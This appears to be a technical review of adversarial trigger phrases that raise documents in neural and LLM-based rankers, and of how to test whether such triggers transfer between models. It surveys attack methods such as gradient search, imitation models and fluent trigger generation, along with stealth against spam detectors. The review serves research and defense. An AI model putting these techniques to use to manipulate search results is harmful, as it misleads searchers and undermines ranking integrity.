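# Transfer of document-promoting trigger phrases between neural ranking models

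## Neural rankers, trigger phrases and the meaning of transfer

A trigger phrase, or trigger, is a short text that raises a document's position in search results when added to the document. Even before neural search, site owners stacked their pages with keywords, a practice that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call term spamming in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*. With neural ranking models, the added words no longer need to match the query, and some triggers look like nonsense. Researchers usually find a trigger by searching on a model whose weights they have, the source model. They then want to know whether the trigger transfers, meaning that it also works on another model, the target model, which might be a commercial search engine's private ranker.

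Claims of transfer are hard to compare, partly because rankers take different inputs and papers use the word "attack" for several different kinds of text.

### How a search system ranks documents

Running a large neural model over every document in a collection takes too long, so most systems work in stages. A fast first stage picks candidates, and one or more slower models, called rerankers, reorder them. Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT*, built a typical pipeline for MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short web passages with queries from the Bing search engine. Their first stage kept 1,000 passages per query, one neural model rescored those, and another compared the best 50 in pairs. Recent systems still use this structure. The experiments in *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a test collection for search over Chinese documents, merge the results of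 three first-stage retrievers and rerank the top 100.

A reranker can only promote a document that the first-stage retriever has returned. Many trigger experiments start from a fixed list of candidates, so they do not test whether the retriever would still return the document after the trigger is added.

The classic first stage is BM25, a non-neural formula that scores documents by their exact matches with query words. It retrieves only documents that contain at least one query word, and a trigger without any query words cannot raise a document's BM25 score.

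A bi-encoder, or dense retriever, turns the query and the document into separate vectors (lists of numbers) and scores the document by the similarity of the two, commonly their dot product. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) showed that this design can beat keyword retrieval at finding passages that answer questions. The document's vector does not depend on the query, so an operator can compute all document vectors in advance, an advantage that *RocketQA* (2020) points out. Adding a trigger to a document therefore changes that document's one stored vector before any query arrives.

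Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, kept the advance computation but gave up the single vector. Their late-interaction model stores a vector for each token of the document, a token being a word or a piece of one, and makes a vector for each token of the query. For every query vector it takes the highest similarity with any document vector, and it adds up these maxima:

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

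Here qᵢ and dⱼ are the vectors of the i-th query token and the j-th document token. Adding words to a document can raise the score because each query vector has more chances of a close match. It can also lower the score, because the encoder computes each token's vector from the whole document, so the added words change the vectors of the words around them.

A cross-encoder reads the query and document together. monoBERT, which Nogueira, Yang and colleagues used as their first reranker, is a version of the pretrained language model BERT. Its input is the query followed by the document, at most 512 tokens in all, and its output is the probability that the document is relevant. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2020) introduced monoT5, which starts from T5, a language model that generates text. The input contains the labels "Query:", "Document:"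 and "Relevant:", and the model learns to continue it with "true" or "false". The score is the probability of "true", computed over those two words alone. monoT5 thus expresses relevance in ordinary English words, which can also appear in a document.

Liu and colleagues fit all these neural designs into one formula:

f(q, d) = g(ψ(q), φ(d), η(q, d))

The functions ψ and φ extract features from the query and the document separately, η extracts features from the pair, and g combines all of these into a score. A bi-encoder usually has no η, so a trigger can affect the score only through φ. In a cross-encoder, a trigger can also disturb how the model relates the document to the query. A phrase that works through η may therefore have no effect on a bi-encoder.

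LLM rerankers are large language models that receive the query and the candidate documents in a prompt. Some score each document separately by asking the model whether it is relevant and using the probability of the answer as the score. Others order a list. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), which introduced the RankGPT method, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 numbered passages and asked them to return the numbers in order of relevance, without scores. A hundred passages did not fit into one prompt, so the model ordered them in windows of 20, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places at a time. A document that starts in last place must finish in the top half of eight consecutive windows to reach the final one, which decides the top ranks.

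Other rerankers compare documents two at a time. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani et al., 2025), which evaluated 22 reranking methods, rates sensitivity to input order as low for methods that score each document separately, medium for those that compare pairs and high for those that order a whole list. So if the target model orders lists, the same trigger may do well or badly depending on where its document appeared in the prompt.

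*RankLLM* (2025) describes the arrival of list-ordering LLMs as a paradigm shift, but the older cross-encoders remain in use. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) describes a hybrid pipeline, which combines BM25 with neural rankers and uses monoT5 to rerank the top 50. *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026) still considers cross-encoders competitive, although they need one model run per candidate. They also held up fairly well against GPT-4. On the 2019 queries of the TREC Deep Learning track, a standard test set, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports a quality score for the top ten results of 50.6 for BM25, 70.5 for monoBERT, 71.8 for the largest monoT5 and 75.6 for GPT-4. Trigger results on monoBERT and monoT5 are therefore still relevant, but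 they can't replace a test on an LLM reranker.

### Four kinds of text that papers call attacks

A universal trigger is a phrase meant to promote many documents across many queries. Someone can add it to any document without knowing what users will search for.

A query-specific trigger is designed to promote a document for one known query. In a typical case, described in *Order-Disorder* (2022), the attacker picks a passage that is irrelevant to the query and inserts a phrase meant to raise the passage in the results. The phrase may contain words from the query, which nearly every ranker rewards, including BM25. Some of the apparent transfer between neural models can therefore be keyword matching.

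An adversarial passage is a whole text built to be retrieved. Because it had no earlier rank, researchers can only measure whether it appears among the results, and that measurement does not convert into a number of places gained.

Rewritten documents are existing texts with changes spread through them. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Information Retrieval*, describe one method that uses only near-synonyms to try to evade spam filters. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, had language models paraphrase passages and add words such as "relevant". In a variant, the language model wrote a summary sentence containing such words and put it in front of the unchanged passage. This variant belongs with the rewritten documents even though the added sentence resembles a trigger, because the sentence differs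 from passage to passage and there is no single phrase to transfer to another model.

The same paper also tests fixed words as simple universal triggers. Parry and colleagues took most of these words from monoT5's own input labels and inserted them by hand, without needing to run a search on a model's weights. They compare their approach with four earlier families of ranking attack, all of which require the attacker to know the query.

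Most published transfer figures are for query-specific triggers, adversarial passages or rewritten documents, and a high figure for any of these is weak evidence that universal triggers transfer. The sections below therefore give the attack type with each figure.

### From text classification to search

Universal triggers were used on other language tasks before search. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for token sequences that would push a language-processing model towards a chosen output whatever the input. They had white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and gradients. Their gradient-guided search used the gradients to estimate which word swaps would shift the output most, and repeated the swaps over many examples. Adding three words to the start of film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on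 positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

Wallace and colleagues also tested transfer, including on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They searched for triggers on two models jointly and kept a third out of the search. For pairs where the second sentence does follow, adding the word "nobody" to it cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on all three models. The trigger transferred largely because all three had learned from the same dataset, in which certain words go along with certain labels, and "nobody" ranked highest among the words that go with contradiction. Other words from the top of that ranking worked as triggers without any search, and "no" alone cut one model's accuracy to 2.26%.

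Transfer was less consistent in reading comprehension, where the trigger was meant to force a fixed wrong answer. For "who" questions, it did so in 48.3% of cases on the source model and in 21.9%, 15.4% and 4.2% of cases on three target models. For "why" questions, one target was more vulnerable than the source, at 49.7% against 31.6%. Wallace and colleagues concluded that their triggers had partly overfitted to the source. When they searched for triggers using two copies of the source model, trained from different random starting points, the "who" figure fell to 34.4% on the source but rose to 28.9%, 33.5% and 7.3% on the three targets. The figures for "why" questions did not change.

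Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, applied the method to search. They fine-tuned the same BERT model twice, once on ClueWeb09, a collection of long web pages, and once on MS MARCO. They had each ranker order 100 candidates per query, then picked ten documents from the top 50 to push down and ten from the bottom 50 to push up. They added five tokens to the start of each document, or three for the shorter MS MARCO passages. They searched for these tokens both for each query separately and across all queries; the second search yields a universal trigger. The results below give the distance a document moved as a share of the maximum possible.

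| Type of trigger | ClueWeb09, down | ClueWeb09, up | MS MARCO, down | MS MARCO, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Query-specific | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Later work sometimes cites this study for the finding that promoting a document is harder than demoting it. That claim comes from a survey by Anand and colleagues, which all three of the study's authors co-wrote, and it is true only of ClueWeb09. On MS MARCO, promotion was easier. The survey also says that universal triggers moved ClueWeb09 documents by 63 and 84 ranks on average. Those numbers look like the normalised shifts of 0.63 and 0.84 with the decimal point missing, since Wang and colleagues put the average drop from universal tokens at 79 positions.

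The searches found some of the same words for unrelated queries. Among the words that demoted documents, "acceptable" was the most striking, and "competition" and "rayon" also recurred. Wang and colleagues took the five most frequent tokens from the query-specific demotion searches and added them to all top-ranked documents, which fell by 83 positions on average, slightly more than with the universal trigger. In the promotion searches, about half of the tokens were words from the query, as one would expect of a working ranker. Many others named natural disasters, especially "tornadoes" and "hurricane", and the universal promotion trigger included "earthquakes" and "childbirth". On ClueWeb09, tokens at the start of a document moved it much further than tokens in the middle or at the end.

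The explanation from natural language inference does not seem to account for the recurring promotion words, because they were rare in the corpus and had little statistical connection with the relevance labels. Wang and colleagues offer two guesses. The bias may come from BERT's pretraining, because similar topics (nature, religion, ethnicity, medicine) appeared after fine-tuning on either dataset. Or it may come from the datasets, since of the 200 ClueWeb09 queries, around 24 concerned diseases and 14 ethnicity.

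How far triggers transfer depends largely on which guess is right. A pretraining bias should appear in other rankers built on BERT, but might not extend beyond them. A dataset bias should affect any ranker trained on the same queries and documents, including monoT5. The study could not settle this because it used one BERT model throughout and never tested a finished trigger on a different model.

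### What counts as transfer

In the strict sense, transfer means applying a finished trigger, unchanged, to a model that played no part in finding it. If trigger t was found on source model S without using any information from target model T, the test compares the rank of document d for query q under T with the rank of d plus t for the same query and model. The test designer chooses how to summarize many such comparisons.

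Both conditions are easy to break without noticing. Wallace and colleagues found that deleting some tokens from their "why" trigger raised its rate on one target from 49.7% to 72.9%. They chose the deletions by querying that target, so the higher rate reflects some fitting to it and only the lower rate measures transfer.

Imitation models are a harder case because the target's behaviour shapes the source model. In *Order-Disorder*, the attacker collects rankings from the target, trains a source model to copy them, and makes the trigger on that copy. The trigger is then used on the target unchanged. Success shows what an attacker with plentiful query access could do, but gives little reason to expect the same from a trigger found on an unrelated public model. A claim of transfer should therefore state whether the source was an imitation of the target or an unrelated model.

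Transfer across queries or datasets is a different question from transfer across models. The recurring words in *BERT Rankers are Brittle* carried over from query to query on one model, and the paper gives no evidence about a second. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) uses "transferability" to mean applying its method to passage ranking and travel itineraries after product search. The method is reused, but it optimises new text for each item it promotes. Transfer across queries and transfer across models can each occur without the other. A universal trigger may work on thousands of unseen queries but fail on every model except its source, and a query-specific trigger may work on several models but only for its own query.

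## How to set up a transfer test

A transfer test measures how far a trigger moves documents in the source model's ranking, then repeats the measurement on one or more target models. The scoring is simple, and most mistakes come from earlier choices, such as which queries and documents to use.

### Choices to make before running the target

The source model should be an unrelated public ranker if the claim is about outsiders, and an imitation of the target if the claim is about attackers who can query the target at length. *Order-Disorder* tested the triggers from each of two imitation models on both the ranker that the model copied and the other ranker, so readers can see how much the imitation helped.

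Targets should include a close relative of the source and at least one ranker of every kind that the claim covers. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a promoting sentence for a given query and document, using MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, as the source. Their targets were two other cross-encoders (ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa), the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding, and RankZephyr, an LLM that orders lists. This is a good range, but Qwen3-Embedding differs from MiniLM in design, size and training data, so if an effect shrinks between the two, you can't tell from this test which difference is responsible.

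A universal trigger needs to be tested on queries that were not used to find it. Wang and colleagues describe no such held-out queries, so some of the large shifts they report for universal triggers may come from fitting to the queries used in the search. *Phantom* (2024), a study of attacks on language models that read retrieved passages, shows that results on new queries and on new models can differ greatly. An adversarial passage made on MS MARCO always reached the top five for questions from another dataset, Natural Questions. One made for the retriever Contriever never reached the top five on two other retrievers, DPR and ANCE. Running the source model on the held-out queries too is therefore worthwhile, because if the trigger already fails there, its failure on the target model can't be attributed to differences between the models.

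Held-out queries should also be typical. Bigdeli and colleagues started with 1,000 MS MARCO queries, and their method for making training examples produced strong ones for 875. They trained on 800 of these and tested on the other 75 plus the 125 queries for which the method had failed. These difficult queries make up 62.5% of the test set but only 12.5% of the original sample. This may partly explain why their sentences put 44.5% of mid-ranked documents into MiniLM's top ten on this test set, compared with 79.5% on the TREC 2019 queries.

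The tester then has to pick documents and record each one's starting rank on every model. For each query, Bigdeli and colleagues took five documents that MiniLM ranked from 51 to 100 and five that it ranked from 996 to 1000. *Order-Disorder* used the five passages that the target model ranked lowest out of 1,000. Parry and colleagues used all 1,000 BM25 results for each query and edited one document at a time. This is the right procedure for a claim about a single page, because neighbouring documents that are edited together compete for the same ranks.

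Longer triggers generally move a document further. On the long ClueWeb09 pages, Wang and colleagues found that a single token could shift a document by 46 places, that the gains slowed after five tokens, and that 20 tokens came close to the largest possible shift. Triggers should therefore be compared at equal lengths. Position also matters, partly because a model that takes only the first 512 tokens as input will not process a phrase at the end of a long page. The best position is hard to predict even in short passages. When the fluent triggers from *Order-Disorder* were transferred from an imitation model to MiniLM, 15.2% of bottom-ranked passages reached the top 100 with the trigger at the start, 9.6% with it in the middle and 17.2% with it at the end.

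Once the search is over, the whole edit should stay fixed, including capitalisation, spacing, position and number of copies. It should be saved as text, because two models may split the same string into different tokens. Some methods make it easy to overlook that the position must stay fixed too. The method in *Led to Mislead* tries several sentences at several positions and keeps the version that a ranker places highest. In a transfer test, that ranker must be the source model.

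### Four measures and how each can mislead

Let rank_M(q, d) be the position of document d for query q on model M, with 1 at the top, and let d + t be the document with the trigger added. The rise of one document is

Δ_M(q, d) = rank_M(q, d) − rank_M(q, d + t)

which is positive when the document moves up. For N pairs of a query and a document, the measures are:

- Success rate = (number of pairs with Δ_M > 0) / N
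- Mean rank change = (1/N) Σ Δ_M(q, d)
- Share reaching the top k = (number of pairs with rank_M(q, d + t) ≤ k) / N
- Transfer ratio = (mean rank change on the target) / (mean rank change on the source)

The success rate counts a rise of one place the same as a rise of 900. A high rate is especially easy to reach at the bottom of a list, where a document in last place can't fall and almost any disturbance may lift it. When Bigdeli and colleagues tested query-specific triggers made with the method of Wang and colleagues, 97.6% of the documents that MiniLM had ranked 996 to 1000 rose on Qwen3-Embedding, by 362.5 places on average, but only 0.4% reached the top ten.

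One method can also have a higher success rate than another but a lower mean gain. One comparison in *Order-Disorder* transferred triggers from an imitation of MiniLM to a BERT-Large ranker. Query-specific triggers from HotFlip, a standard gradient-based search, raised 88.4% of passages, by an average of 39.1 places. The paper's own query-specific triggers raised only 47.2%, but the average was 316.2 places. HotFlip had the higher success rate, but most of its gains were too small to matter.

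Mean rank change depends heavily on where documents start. The sentences in *Led to Mislead* lifted mid-ranked documents by an average of 59.7 places on MiniLM and 129.1 on Qwen3-Embedding. A document at rank 100 can rise by at most 99 places, so many of these documents must have started far lower on Qwen3-Embedding. Bigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that these lower starting ranks inflate the averages. The share of documents reaching the top ten fell from 44.5% on MiniLM to 27.6% on Qwen3-Embedding, even though the transfer ratio for mean rank change was 216%, which would imply that the attack worked about twice as well on Qwen3-Embedding.

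One remedy is to use documents that start in the same range of ranks on both models. Another is to divide each rise by the largest rise possible, which is rank_M(q, d) − 1. Wang and colleagues scaled their results in a similar way but used the absolute size of the shift, which counts a fall as a rise, so a transfer test should keep the sign.

The share of documents reaching the top k comes closest to what users see, but it depends on which other documents they are ranked against. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) ranked passages against the whole collection when testing dense retrievers, but against only 100 BM25 candidates when testing rerankers. A top-five share of 30% is harder to reach against the whole collection. Some documents may also have been in the target model's top k before the edit, so a report should give the share before and after.

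A transfer ratio does not show the size of either effect. It is unstable when the source effect is near zero and meaningless when that effect is negative. It can also be well below 100% when the success rate is higher on the target model than on the source. In *Order-Disorder*, HotFlip triggers made on an imitation of BERT-Large raised documents by a mean of 173.3 places on the imitation and 42.6 on BERT-Large itself, a ratio of 25%, but the success rate was 68.8% on the imitation and 87.4% on BERT-Large.

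### An invented example

In this made-up example, five documents start at ranks 996 to 1000 on both models, and the tester edits them one at a time. On the source model, each document rises to rank 100, a gain of 896 to 900 places. On the target model, the document at rank 996 falls 4 places and the other four each rise 10.

| Measure | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 80% |
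| Mean rank change | 898 | (4 × 10 − 4) / 5 = 7.2 |
| Share reaching the top 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Transfer ratio | | 7.2 / 898 = 0.8% |

A paper could truthfully report that this trigger succeeds on 80% of documents on an unseen model, but with ten results to a page, the four successful documents have only moved from page 100 to page 99. If random words of the same length raised the same documents by 7 places on average, the trigger would have added only 0.2 places.

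### Controls

Every control should go into the same documents at the same position as the trigger.

| Text added | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random words of equal length | Any added text would have moved the document as far |
| The query itself | No text in that position could move the document on this target |
| An ordinary sentence relevant to the query | The target is properly rewarding useful content |
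| The same trigger, on the source | The trigger never worked, or the code is faulty |

Random words are the most important control, and one draw is not enough. Tamber and Lin sampled five random passages or sentences per query to reduce the influence of any single choice. Parry and colleagues instead used fixed control words with the same number of tokens as their triggers. On the smallest monoT5 and the 2019 queries, five copies of the control "information:" raised documents by 111.7 places, compared with 12.8 for "relevant:", which comes from the model's own input labels. Without the control, the 12.8-place rise would have looked like evidence that the label has a special effect on that model.

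Ranking an unchanged copy of the document is an easy extra check for rank changes caused by ties. The BM25 system that Parry and colleagues used ignores the word "information", so adding it left the scores the same. The edited documents still dropped by 2.4 places on average because they lost ties with the originals.

Inserting the whole query provides a reference point rather than a minimum that triggers must beat, since it outperformed the optimised triggers in most of the *Order-Disorder* comparisons. Comparing a query-specific trigger with an insertion of only the query words it contains shows whether the trigger does more than match keywords. This comparison matters for *Led to Mislead* because much of the transfer there could be ordinary keyword matching. Its training examples had to contain at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and its top-ranked documents.

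When the test uses a universal trigger, the relevant sentence has to change with every query, while the trigger stays the same. If the two score equally, the target model still has a serious fault, because one fixed phrase works as well as a sentence written for each query.

### Statistical tests

Five documents for one query are not five independent observations, because anything unusual about the query affects them all. The safer procedure is to average within each query and subtract the control:

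D_q = (mean rise with the trigger) − (mean rise with random words)

The next step is to test whether D_q differs from zero across queries. The 100 queries and 500 passages in *Order-Disorder* would give 100 observations, one per query. A paired t-test is the usual choice, but a few very large jumps can dominate the result. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences many times, relies less on how the differences are distributed.

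A significance test may not make the comparison the reader needs. The paired t-tests in *Led to Mislead* compare the new attack with the best rival attack, so they don't show whether either beats random words. In a large sample, even a very small effect can be significant. On the largest monoT5 and the 2020 queries, "relevant:" raised documents by an average of 0.2 places and only 41% of them rose, yet Parry and colleagues found the change significant.

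Testing many triggers also risks false positives. Parry and colleagues tested 21 strings, each with one to five copies at the start, at the end or at random places, for a total of 315 combinations per model. At the usual 5% threshold, about 16 of these would pass by chance if none had any effect. For their comparison across different rankers, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A tester can avoid most of these false positives by choosing one trigger on the source model and running only that one on the target.

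A related but less obvious error is choosing the best position separately for each target. Parry and colleagues' comparison of rankers lists a preferred setting for each model. On the 2019 queries, five copies of "relevant:" raised documents by 63.6 places when placed at the start for monoT5, and by 6.9 places when placed at the end for ELECTRA. The second figure is 11% of the first, but this is not strictly a transfer ratio, because the trigger's position changed along with the model. The result for the start position on ELECTRA is presumably lower and could be negative. The 6.9 is still useful for showing what an attacker could achieve by tuning on ELECTRA, as long as it is labelled as a tuned result.

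To show that a search method produces transferable triggers, a test needs several triggers from separate runs of that method. A single universal trigger counts as only one sample of the method's output, even when it is tested on many queries.

### Checklist for reading a transfer claim

- What kind of text did the researchers add, and did it contain words from the query?
- Did the source model learn from the target's rankings?
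- Did they fix the wording, position and number of copies before they ran the target?
- For a universal trigger, did they test on queries that the search had not used, and are those queries typical?
- Where did the documents start on the target, and how many candidates did they compete with?
- Does the paper give the success rate, the mean rank change and the share reaching the top ten, with the last also measured before the edit?
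- Does it give the source result for the same queries and documents?
- How far did random words of equal length move the documents on the target?
- How many triggers and settings did the researchers try, and did they correct for that number?
- Does the statistical test treat queries, rather than single documents, as the observations?
- Did the edited document go back through indexing and first-stage retrieval, or did the test begin with a fixed list?

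## Choosing the source model for BERT cross-encoder targets

When the target is a private cross-encoder, the source model can be an independent ranker, such as a BERT model fine-tuned on public data, or an imitation of the target. Triggers from a good imitation model usually work better on the target, but this advantage seems to come more from training the source on the right kind of queries and passages than from copying one particular model.

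### How imitation works

A result list gives the order of documents but no scores, so an imitation model has to learn from the order alone. *PRADA* (2022), an attack that swaps words in a document for near-synonyms, simply labelled the target's top results as relevant and the others as irrelevant, then trained a BERT ranker to tell them apart.

*Order-Disorder* kept more of the order by training a BERT ranker on pairs of passages from the same list to put the higher one first. The roughly 2.7 million pairs came from MS MARCO result lists, using the top 25 passages and four others for each query. The ranker had already been trained on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. This earlier training raised the share of MiniLM's top ten that the imitation ranker reproduced from 72.3% to 77.0%. Training it first on MS MARCO instead did no better.

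An imitation model can also go out of date when its target is retrained. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) simulates target models being retrained as documents are added, removed or found to be manipulated. It then trains the imitation model for another round to keep it close to the target.

### Measuring similarity to the target

*Order-Disorder* compares result lists in two ways. Top-ten overlap is the share of the target's first ten results that also appear in the imitation's first ten, in any order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also takes order into account:

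RBO = (1 − p) Σₖ pᵏ⁻¹ · Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the share of documents that the two top-k lists have in common, and p sets how quickly the weights shrink further down the list. *Order-Disorder* uses p = 0.7, which gives the first term 30% of the weight and the first ten terms 97%. If two rankers agree on everything except the order of the top two documents, their top-ten overlap is 100% but their RBO is 70%.

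The imitation of MiniLM reached an overlap of 77.0% and an RBO of 66.1% with its target, while the imitation of BERT-Large reached 71.3% and 63.0%. The researchers report 75.3% and 64.4% for two copies of one BERT ranker with different random starting points, which would make both imitations about as close to their targets as one could expect. But they also describe these figures as an independent ranker's agreement with BERT-Large. If the second description is correct, the independent ranker resembled BERT-Large more than the imitation did.

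A high overlap doesn't show that the imitation learned anything specific to its target. The imitation of MiniLM shared 68.6% of its top ten with BERT-Large, only 2.7 percentage points less than BERT-Large's own imitation did. Both measures also depend mostly on ordinary passages near the top of the list, whereas the attacks add unusual text to passages at the bottom. Two rankers can agree on ordinary passages and still score the altered ones differently, for example because their gradients point in different directions.

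### The *Order-Disorder* results

The targets were BERT-Large and MiniLM. The researchers put six-word query-specific triggers at the start of 500 bottom-ranked passages, five for each of 100 TREC 2019 queries, and compared three families of method:

- Collisions are texts that have nothing to do with the query in meaning but that a ranker scores as relevant. Aggressive collisions maximise the score alone, regularised ones add a penalty for unlikely text, and natural ones come from a language model steered towards a high score. All three came from an independent BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO.
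- HotFlip triggers came from the two imitation models.
- PAT, the paper's own method, also used the imitation models. It looks for words that raise the score, read fluently and fit the passage.

The table gives mean rank changes, with the transfer ratio in brackets.

| Text added | Source model | On the source | On BERT-Large | On MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive collisions | Independent BERT | 658.2 | 116.5 (18%) | 39.7 (6%) |
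| Regularised collisions | Independent BERT | 634.1 | 58.6 (9%) | 31.0 (5%) |
| Natural collisions | Independent BERT | 608.3 | 298.0 (49%) | 154.0 (25%) |
| HotFlip | Imitation of BERT-Large | 173.3 | 42.6 (25%) | 10.9 (6%) |
| HotFlip | Imitation of MiniLM | 150.9 | 39.1 (26%) | 12.0 (8%) |
| PAT | Imitation of BERT-Large | 471.5 | 417.3 (89%) | 268.5 (57%) |
| PAT | Imitation of MiniLM | 485.7 | 316.2 (65%) | 373.4 (77%) |
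| The query itself | None | | 949.8 | 944.7 |

The ratios are approximate because the source and target tests may have used different passages. Inserting the query raised passages by an average of 984.9 places on the imitation of BERT-Large, so their average starting rank must have been about 986 or worse. They were probably the passages that the imitation itself ranked last.

Inserting the query raised passages more than twice as far as the best PAT triggers did, but PAT triggers are harder to notice. At one setting, a spam detector flagged 80% of the passages with an inserted query and 14% of those with a PAT trigger. At a stricter setting, it flagged 98% and 86%, so PAT is stealthy only if the filter is fairly lenient.

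PAT triggers worked better when they came from an imitation of the target model, but the size of the benefit varied. On MiniLM, 15.2% of passages reached the top 100 with triggers from its own imitation, compared with 6.0% with triggers from BERT-Large's. On BERT-Large, the figures were 21.6% with its own imitation and 19.4% with MiniLM's. MiniLM's imitation had more top-ten overlap with its target than BERT-Large's did, but its triggers had a lower transfer ratio, keeping 77% of their effect compared with 89%.

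HotFlip gained almost nothing from a matched source. Its triggers raised passages on MiniLM by 12.0 places with the matched imitation model and by 10.9 with the unmatched one. The study had no random-word control, so random words might do as well.

The researchers take the sharp drop in the collisions' effect as proof that transferable attacks need imitation models, but that comparison changes both the attack method and the source model. Natural collisions from the independent ranker also did far better on both targets than HotFlip triggers from matched imitations, so imitation can't be the only factor.

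A better comparison holds the method constant. The researchers also ran PAT on an independent BERT ranker that they had trained only on MS MARCO, and tested those triggers on MiniLM. The triggers put 2.4% of the 500 passages (12) in the top 50, compared with 3.8% (19) for the imitation of BERT-Large and 10.2% (51) for the imitation of MiniLM. Copying the target had a large effect, while copying a different model was little better than not copying at all. The paper does not report the mean rank change for this test, or an equivalent test on BERT-Large, where the imitation of MiniLM did nearly as well as the imitation of BERT-Large.

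Several of the published figures look inconsistent:

- The results for inserting the query are identical, in all six columns, for the independent BERT ranker and for MiniLM. One row is probably a copying error. The MiniLM row is more likely to be genuine, since a later study by another team measured a similar rise of 955.1 places on that model.
- PAT has a success rate of 47.2% from the imitation of MiniLM to BERT-Large, but above 92% on the other three paths. A variant of PAT has a similarly odd 66.2%. Both are arithmetically possible, but it would be strange for half of the passages at the very bottom to stay there when weaker triggers moved most of them. If 47.2% is a misprint, HotFlip's higher success rate on that path may not be real.
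- The text credits PAT with lifting 20.4% of passages into MiniLM's top 100. In the table of results that figure belongs to a variant without the fluency condition, and full PAT has 15.2%.
- The introduction mentions a success rate of nearly 98% and nearly 40% of passages in the top 100. Only variants without some or all of the naturalness conditions come close to these numbers.
- In the comparison of trigger positions, the query-insertion figure of 81.8% appears under a top-100 heading but matches the top-50 result elsewhere.

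### Whether fluent triggers transfer better

Natural collisions kept far more of their effect than aggressive ones when transferred, although they were slightly weaker on the source model. This may be because a search free to use any tokens finds strings that exploit quirks of the source model, while a language model keeps the search closer to ordinary words that other rankers also score as relevant. Consistent with this, the types with fewer grammar issues transferred better: Grammarly counted 88 issues for natural collisions, 114 for aggressive ones and 137 for regularised ones.

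By contrast, removing the fluency and passage-fit conditions from PAT raised its transfer ratio from 89% to 97% on BERT-Large and from 77% to 86% on MiniLM. Human annotators rated the fluency of the MiniLM triggers at 4.35 out of 5 with the conditions and 2.68 without them.

These results may be compatible. If the source is a close copy of the target, the two may share the quirks that an unconstrained search exploits, in which case a fluency condition only restricts the search. With an independent source, the same condition might prevent overfitting to that source. Running PAT with and without its conditions on the independent ranker would test this, but the paper does not report that comparison.

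Word choice is another possible explanation. The researchers did not count how many query words each kind of text contained. In their one printed example, the query is "what type of eruption does pavolf have". The unconstrained trigger, "this type known protovolf", contains "type" and part of "pavolf", and it moved the passage from rank 998 to 14. The full PAT trigger, "is known as torvolf", lacks "type" and moved the passage to 65. One example is weak evidence, but it shows how a fluency condition can push out query words. Shuffling the words of a natural collision would be a useful control, because it reduces fluency without changing the vocabulary.

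### Later tests with weaker and independent sources

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, measured the effect of using a poor imitation of the target or none at all. They trained two imitations of MiniLM, again the target, one on its results for 6,837 MS MARCO queries and the other on its results for only 200. Their third source was an independent BERT ranker trained on Natural Questions. They used each source for PAT, for query-specific triggers made with the method of Wang and colleagues, and for their own method, IDEM. In IDEM, a language model writes sentences linking the query to the document, and the source ranker only helps choose a sentence and where to insert it.

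Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) used the same three sources in *EMPRA* and added a method they call surrogate-agnostic (a surrogate is a source model that stands in for the target). The method takes a sentence from the document, shifts its vector towards the query or the top-ranked document, and turns the result back into text. It doesn't need an imitation model, but it uses a ranker to pick the final sentence and its position, so the choice of source still affects the result.

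The next table combines the two studies' results for passages that MiniLM ranked in the last five places out of 1,000, across 1,000 MS MARCO queries. It gives the mean rank change on MiniLM, with the share of passages that reached the top ten in brackets.

| | Imitation, 6,837 queries | Imitation, 200 queries | Independent ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten overlap with MiniLM | 73.1% | 41.0% | 27.3% |
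| RBO with MiniLM | 66.2% | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| PAT | 589.1 (6.2%) | 221.7 (0.8%) | 92.9 (0.0%) |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 965.5 (61.5%) | 565.1 (9.0%) | 845.2 (17.7%) |
| IDEM | 933.0 (54.3%) | 890.7 (39.6%) | 866.2 (29.1%) |
| EMPRA | 948.4 (64.9%) | 909.9 (47.5%) | 884.4 (35.1%) |

All the figures for the three older methods come from Chen and colleagues. The *EMPRA* paper repeats many of them, so the two papers are not independent evidence on these queries.

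The good imitation was the best source for every method, but the poor 200-query imitation was not always better than the independent ranker. It produced worse triggers with Wang and colleagues' method and better ones with PAT. The similarity measures also rank these two sources differently, with the 200-query imitation having higher top-ten overlap but lower RBO. A few hundred result lists may therefore not be enough to build a useful imitation, and a single similarity score may not show whether they are.

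The mean rank change understates the loss. With the independent ranker as the source, the method of Wang and colleagues kept 88% of the mean rise it had with the good imitation, but its share of passages in the top ten fell by more than two thirds. These results also count against fluency as a general explanation for transfer. PAT's text was much more natural, as measured by a language model, but its success depended far more on the source model.

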